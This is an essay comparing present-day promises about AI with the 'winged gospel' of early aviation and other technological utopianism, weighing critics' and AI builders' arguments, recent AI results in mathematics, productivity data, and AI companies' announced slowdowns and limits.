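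The test is a good one, but Barkett applies it rather harshly. Amodei also lists five things that limit what intelligence can achieve, including the speed of the physical world, the need for data and the constraints that people impose. Barkett accepts this as a real attempt to set bounds. And Amodei disowned the role of the lone leader who delivers his people, which someone can do while still predicting enormous changes. Barkett's stronger point is that neither Altman nor Amodei mentions competitors, revenue or investors in his essay, so a reader could forget that both men expect to sell the technology they describe.

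Barkett concludes that the resemblance between the two essays probably comes from the position both firms occupy, since rival firms have reason to sound different from each other. Two essays are weak evidence for this, and there is a simpler explanation. Farrell recounts that people who left OpenAI founded Anthropic, and former colleagues may well share a vocabulary.

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) tried to measure the pattern across more writers. Pérez-Urbina started with 19 people who run leading AI companies or invest in them, gathered 32 texts, and kept two each from the seven people who had written most on the subject. These 14 texts date from 2017 to 2025. Pérez-Urbina then labelled each sentence that expressed one of twelve beliefs about technology's superiority, contradicted one, or responded to a worry about AI.

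Each text's score is the weighted count of sentences that favor the doctrine minus the weighted count of those that oppose it, per 1,000 words. For example, if a 2,000-word text has six sentences expressing the belief that technology is the engine of progress, that is three per 1,000 words. This belief has a weight of two, so the text gains six points.

In 10 of the 14 texts, the writer describes a utopian or nearly utopian future and presents technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. That combination is very close to technological utopianism as Corn understood it. The scores also rose over time for five of the seven authors. Sundar Pichai of Google, for instance, wrote a balanced text in 2020 and a strongly favorable, one-sided one in 2025.

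Unlike Corn's utopians, who ignored the downsides, the executives acknowledge risks in 13 of the 14 texts, all but Andreessen's manifesto. Pérez-Urbina is unimpressed, because in all 13 the writer then manages, justifies or resolves the concern in a way that favors technology.

The count is good evidence of how a few prolific executives write. It doesn't show that they are more utopian than the heads of drug companies or banks, because the study has no comparison group. The study may also have favored enthusiasts by choosing the people who had written most about AI and society.

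Pérez-Urbina and Barkett disagree about Amodei. Pérez-Urbina puts "Machines of Loving Grace" in a milder class called "Benign Techno-Optimism", whose writers have great hopes for technology but deny that it guarantees progress and propose non-technical remedies. This reading gives Amodei's qualifications some weight. But Pérez-Urbina wonders whether even this milder optimism could serve the industry as a "strategic shield" against more radical criticism.

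### What the faith may cost

In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, Karpf argues that AGI has become a convenient miracle, due to arrive just when the world's problems look hopeless. His clearest example is climate change. Schmidt has said that the world will miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI to solve the problem than hold AI back to save energy. Karpf accepts that the believers may turn out to be right about AGI, but he objects to neglecting present problems in the hope that it will solve them.

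Mosco gives a case in which such a belief did harm. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies built networks on the assumption that customers would come, much as some aircraft makers had believed the forecasts of 1945. By late 2002 many of the companies were bankrupt and the industry had shed 500,000 jobs in the United States. Mosco blames deregulation and dishonest accounting as well as misplaced faith.

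In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) finds the plot of the Book of Revelation in stories about AI. A prophecy is followed by tribulation and mortal danger, and then a rescuer brings a flawed world to paradise. In the AI version, the rescuer is the researcher who makes the machine safe. These stories also divide people into the saved and the lost, and Thelot expects that only those who can afford the technology will be saved. That fear is reasonable, though it conflicts with what Altman says he wants.

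Thelot also infers from the resemblance that policymakers should give less weight to warnings about AI. This does not follow, because people could also have dismissed Edwardian warnings about air raids as apocalyptic, and they would have been wrong.

A few enthusiasts have turned belief in AI into a formal religion. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future to worship a godhead based on AI. Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, describes what happened to it in *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, an article adapted from his book *Tech Agnostic*. Levandowski closed the church in 2021, gave its remaining funds of about $172,000 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, and announced in 2023 that he was starting again with a "couple thousand people". Epstein admits that some people who talk about AI in religious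 terms may not be entirely serious. That doubt applies to the church, as it did to the weddings in airplanes, and the church is little evidence of what most engineers believe.

### Who cites Corn

Critics of AI don't seem to quote Corn regularly, despite the close fit between the promises he describes and those made for AI. "The Winged Gospel" is absent from the reference lists of Barkett and Pérez-Urbina and from Thelot's footnotes. Farrell, Karpf and Epstein do not mention it in the pieces discussed above, and neither do van Geuns or The Frailest Thing. It is also missing from *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen's introduction in The Immanent Frame to a 2026 collection of essays on AI and religion.

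So the first group, authors who cite Corn's book when writing about AI, is empty so far. A reference could still turn up in the notes to the longer books by Becker, Epstein, Noble or the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, or in the book on AI hype by Bender and Hanna. But Corn is evidently not a standard authority for this argument. Critics could take the comparison between the winged gospel and AI from him, though few, if any, seem to have done so.

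The second group would be authors who cite the book when writing about earlier computing or the internet. Corn made that connection himself. Mosco comes nearest to it among the others, though he does not cite "The Winged Gospel". His lecture on internet myths cites *Imagining Tomorrow* (1986), a volume Corn edited, for a chapter by Susan Douglas on amateur radio operators. The line about the kingdom of peace comes from there.

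The remaining writers form the third group, which reaches a similar conclusion from other sources. Barkett relies on Mosco and on sociologists who study how expectations shape technology. Pérez-Urbina takes the term "solutionism", the habit of treating social troubles as problems with a technical fix, from Morozov. Thelot uses Robert Geraci's work on "apocalyptic AI". Farrell's precedent is alchemy, whose practitioners also promised wealth and endless life and had influence with rulers. Ballatore and Natale (2023), in *Technological failures, controversies and the myth of AI*, find their precedent in AI's own series of failures and revivals since the 1950s. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, starts from a more basic objection, that the term does not refer to any coherent set of technologies.

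Writers on AI as a religion cite the historian David F. Noble rather than Corn. Scott and Klassen call AI the latest chapter in what Noble named "the religion of technology", and the essay in The Frailest Thing centers on him. Noble's *The Religion of Technology* (1997) has chapters on atomic weapons, space exploration, artificial intelligence and genetic engineering, but none on aviation.

Corn wrote mainly about the public that greeted a new machine, while Noble writes about the people who build machines, and he insists that religion literally shaped their work. He argues that technology and Christianity developed together in the West from about the year 1000, when monks began to see the useful arts as a way to recover the perfection Adam had lost, and that engineers have worked in that spirit ever since. In his chapter on AI, he says that pioneers of the field pursued a mind without a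 body as a step toward immortality.

Noble's evidence is strongest for spaceflight. In an extract from that chapter, *The Ascent of the Saints* (1997), the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun predicts that once people can look down on Earth from an orbiting station, "fratricidal war will be banished". This repeats the winged gospel's promise of peace, with a space station in place of the airplane. Noble also describes prayer groups at NASA's centers and a deputy administrator, Hugh Dryden, who was a licensed Methodist lay preacher. Patheos' *The Religious History of the Space Race*, which mentions the "winged gospel" and then turns to Noble, is also about spaceflight.

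But devout engineers may build rockets for the same reasons as everyone else. Noble concedes that von Braun, who had been a Nazi Party member and an SS officer, can look like an opportunist whose religious statements sometimes seem "prepackaged". Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles’ “The Religion of Technology”* suggests that, contrary to Noble's account, the desire for better technology came first, and people in a Christian culture then justified it in Christian terms to avoid accusations of worldliness or magic.

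If the reviewer is right, much of Noble's case fails, because it is about what drove the engineers. Corn would lose less. His account of revivalism would suffer, but the predictions that believers in flight made can still be compared with what happened, whatever their motives. That makes Corn more useful than Noble for judging how far to trust a promise about AI. Scott and Klassen, however, come close to Corn's explanation without citing him. They compare the present excitement over AI to a tent revival, particularly the Second Great Awakening of the early nineteenth century.

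## The case that the comparison proves little, and where the two sides part

Few critics of AI have compared it with the winged gospel, which may be why nobody seems to have published a rebuttal. But some people who build AI or write about it have made arguments that a rebuttal could use. The two sides disagree about whether flight is a fair sample of past promises, what religious language proves, whether AI can act on human problems more directly than an airplane could, and what to make of AI builders who fear what they are building.

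### Whether flight is a fair sample

People remember the winged gospel as a gospel because much of what it promised never happened. When a bold forecast comes true, it looks in hindsight like good judgment, and nobody cites it as an example of faith. A historian looking for technological utopianism will therefore find mostly disappointments, and a critic who uses those cases to predict that AI will disappoint is reasoning from a biased sample.

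This argument has no well-known advocate, though Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, comes close to it when he hopes that AI can be the latest in "a long line of technological miracles". His examples are medical. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. But these examples are also a biased sample, since he picked successes.

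Lindbergh's version of the gospel, as Corn describes it, mostly came true. In a passage that Airminded quotes, Corn says Lindbergh's version was that air travel would be commonplace and large planes would shuttle between cities, unhampered by the weather. Weather still delays flights, but the rest was right. Corn counts this vision as part of the same faith as the prophecies of immortality.

A fair sample would have to be chosen by what people promised, not by how the inventions turned out. Someone could collect every claim about a new invention in, say, the 1910 volumes of several general magazines and score each one against what had happened fifty years later. The sample would then include vaccines and refrigeration as well as airplanes, along with machines now forgotten because they never worked. Technical and social promises would need separate scores. Neither Corn nor Mosco set out to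 do this.

Critics can still answer that the telegraph, radio and television all worked, yet none brought the peace people promised. Those failures can't be blamed on Mosco choosing machines that didn't work. He did choose the prophecies, but it is hard to think of any machine that brought the lasting peace its promoters expected. The selection objection is therefore strong against the general claim that new technologies disappoint, but weak against the narrower claim that they don't bring peace and brotherhood. Medicine might do quite well in a fair sample, which would support Amodei's forecast of cures more than his hope for an "eternal 1991".

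If a count of this kind found that social promises came true about as often as technical ones, critics would lose most of their argument from history. If it found that social promises came true much less often, regardless of the technology, defenders of AI could no longer blame the choice of examples.

### What religious words prove

A claim can be true even if the person making it sounds like a preacher. Farrell, who is on the critics' side, accepts Becker's view that the grand visions of AI are "not inherently stupid". He also considers whether they were useful. The sociologist Max Weber argued that fear of damnation drove Calvinists to work and save, which built up the capital that the modern economy needed to start. Farrell suggests, without being sure, that dreams of eternal life may similarly have led people to build AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and expensive.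 He also thinks that such a faith can produce real advances and still be wrong about where they lead.

Predictions made in plain language can also be wrong. Wilbur Wright used no religious words when he ruled out a flight from New York to Paris.

People also use exalted language about things that have already happened. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open mathematical problems, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson responded with a post called *The Mathocalypse*. The title jokingly compares the release to the end of the world, but the proofs were real. According to Aaronson (2026), one of them proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard to solve even approximately. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove it for as long as he had known her.

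Critics could reply that the order matters. Aaronson used the word after the results came out, while Lawson described his Alti-man three years before he built an airliner. Exalted language that comes before any results may well show that people believe more than the evidence supports. That is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't tell us what the evidence will show.

Farrell's own forecast shows the risk of discounting AI claims too heavily. He wrote in June 2025 that he, like most members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, did not expect current methods to produce self-improving AGI anytime soon. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), by November 2026 Anthropic took the prospect seriously enough to delay using its new models to improve later ones. The delay does not prove that self-improving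 AI is close, but anyone who dismissed the technical claims of 2025 because they sounded religious was badly prepared for 2026.

What believers do when a predicted date passes is a better sign of faith than their vocabulary. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, so readers can check between 2031 and 2036, though "could" allows for the cures not arriving. If the diseases remain and he explains what he got wrong, he will have behaved like a forecaster. If he only moves the date and stays just as confident, the critics will have much stronger evidence than they have now.

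### A machine that does research

The best argument against the comparison is that an airplane only moves people and cargo, so any effect it has on poverty or war depends on what people do with it. But AI can do some of the work itself, including research. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that he trained as a biologist and joined the field of AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up the search for treatments.

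Recent results in mathematics strongly support this argument. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

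OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems and got the 372 results, a rate of roughly 9 per cent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63 per cent of these results are full solutions and only 21 per cent are counterexamples. They estimate the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. The family plane failed partly because of its cost, so this price matters to the comparison.

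These technical promises have come true, but the consequences for everyone else are less clear. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the 372 results. One is a faster way to compute the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but the gain is so tiny that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He also says that people who harp on the lack of practical uses misunderstand mathematics, because its progress eventually leads to progress in science and technology.

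The mathematician David Bessis raised a different worry in *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026), published in April, before most of these results. He quotes his colleague Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves. On that view, AI could solve the famous problems without giving mathematicians the understanding they wanted from the solutions. Moshkovitz found the paper on the Unique Games Conjecture impossible to read without help from AI, though she thought there was a lot to learn from it.

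Data on software show the gap between output and use more exactly. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity* that autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised coding activity by 40 per cent. Adding agents that write code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But developers started only 50 per cent more projects and put out only 30 per cent more releases.

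The researchers did not estimate releases for the agents that work alone, because those agents cannot release software directly. So 140 per cent is probably the fairer figure to compare with 30 per cent. If a developer without AI does 100 units of coding for every ten releases, a developer with the first two kinds of tool does 240 units for every 13, or about 18 units per release instead of ten.

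The number of new apps in four popular app stores has risen since early 2025, but downloads and reviews have not risen to match. The researchers infer that many of the new apps have few or no users.

*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in research. In some fields researchers are posting twice as many preprints as they were less than a year earlier, but the value of the additional papers is hard to judge. Harm can also grow more slowly than output. The number of known software flaws has grown much faster than the number attackers are known to have exploited.

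Defenders of AI can fairly reply that the delay may be temporary. Demirer and his colleagues attribute it to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and testing the product, and Demirer expects AI to ease some of them. Downloads are also an imperfect measure of benefit, because people have limited time for apps and a company that writes a program for its own staff won't put it in an app store.

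The argument is most convincing for the promise to cure disease, because a drug that works will cure a patient whatever anyone believes about technology, though someone still has to run the trials, make the drug and pay for it. It is weaker for the promise to end poverty, which depends more on governments and on who owns the machines. AI seems to have little advantage over the airplane in bringing peace, because peace depends on people who may not want it.

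A critic should concede some of the argument if later studies find that releases and use have caught up with coding, and more of it if deaths from major diseases begin to fall much faster than before. A defender should do the same if AI keeps solving research problems for another ten years while sickness and poverty follow their old trends.

### Builders who fear their own machine

Unlike Corn's utopians, the heads of the AI companies promise cures and warn of catastrophe in the same essays. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, write that AI is already helping to find treatments for diseases. They also call for limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI that surpasses people, may become relative to humans.

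The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their statement that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control. Believers in the winged gospel did not usually talk about the airplane this way.

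But some people, including Squier, both hoped and feared. Holman points out that people commonly hope a new weapon will make war unthinkable. One difference is that Squier's warning about rival powers was a reason to buy more aircraft, while Altman and Brockman want limits, though they also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

Altman and Brockman's proposal is closer to the British plans for an international air force, which also relied on shared control. Noel Baker said how many aircraft his force would need, what they would cost and where to base them. Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen if one did not. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls their post a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is too harsh, because Altman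 and Brockman do say that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Still, Noel Baker's plan was far more definite, and governments would not adopt it.

Even if AI warnings resemble British fears of bombing, that would not discredit them, since bombers did destroy cities. Religious talk of the end times is a less comforting comparison for the builders, and Thelot supports it with a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of an apocalypse. But the selection problem applies again, because any list of predictions of the literal end of the world can contain only failures, since nobody would be left to compile it if one had come true.

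In the Christian story as Thelot describes it, the cataclysm is inevitable and has to come before paradise. Amodei, however, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice", and says the danger depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. Thelot could answer that this makes the builders the rescuers. But Amodei also wants legislation, so he is not asking people to rely on the builders alone.

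A more cynical reading is that the warnings are good advertising, because a machine that could end the world sounds powerful enough to be worth buying. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) compares Altman's worries to a headline in the satirical newspaper *The Onion*. But the companies can point to delays in their own work. OpenAI says that it paused training of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones.

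These are small sacrifices for so large a danger. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a Reuters report that the 14-day wait is far shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require, and that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it suggests investors didn't expect the wait to hurt the company much.

Some of the harshest critics of the wait think the danger is real. After Amodei's September essay, Olle Häggström compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and said Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström concludes that 85 would have been more accurate. He wants AI development to stop, while Thelot wants policymakers to give the warnings less weight, so no change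 in what Amodei does could satisfy both.

The warnings would be more believable if a company held back a finished model for many months while a rival sold one like it, or let outside inspectors stop its training. If the companies relax each limit as soon as it costs them sales, the cynics will have a strong case about the companies' motives, but not about whether the danger exists.
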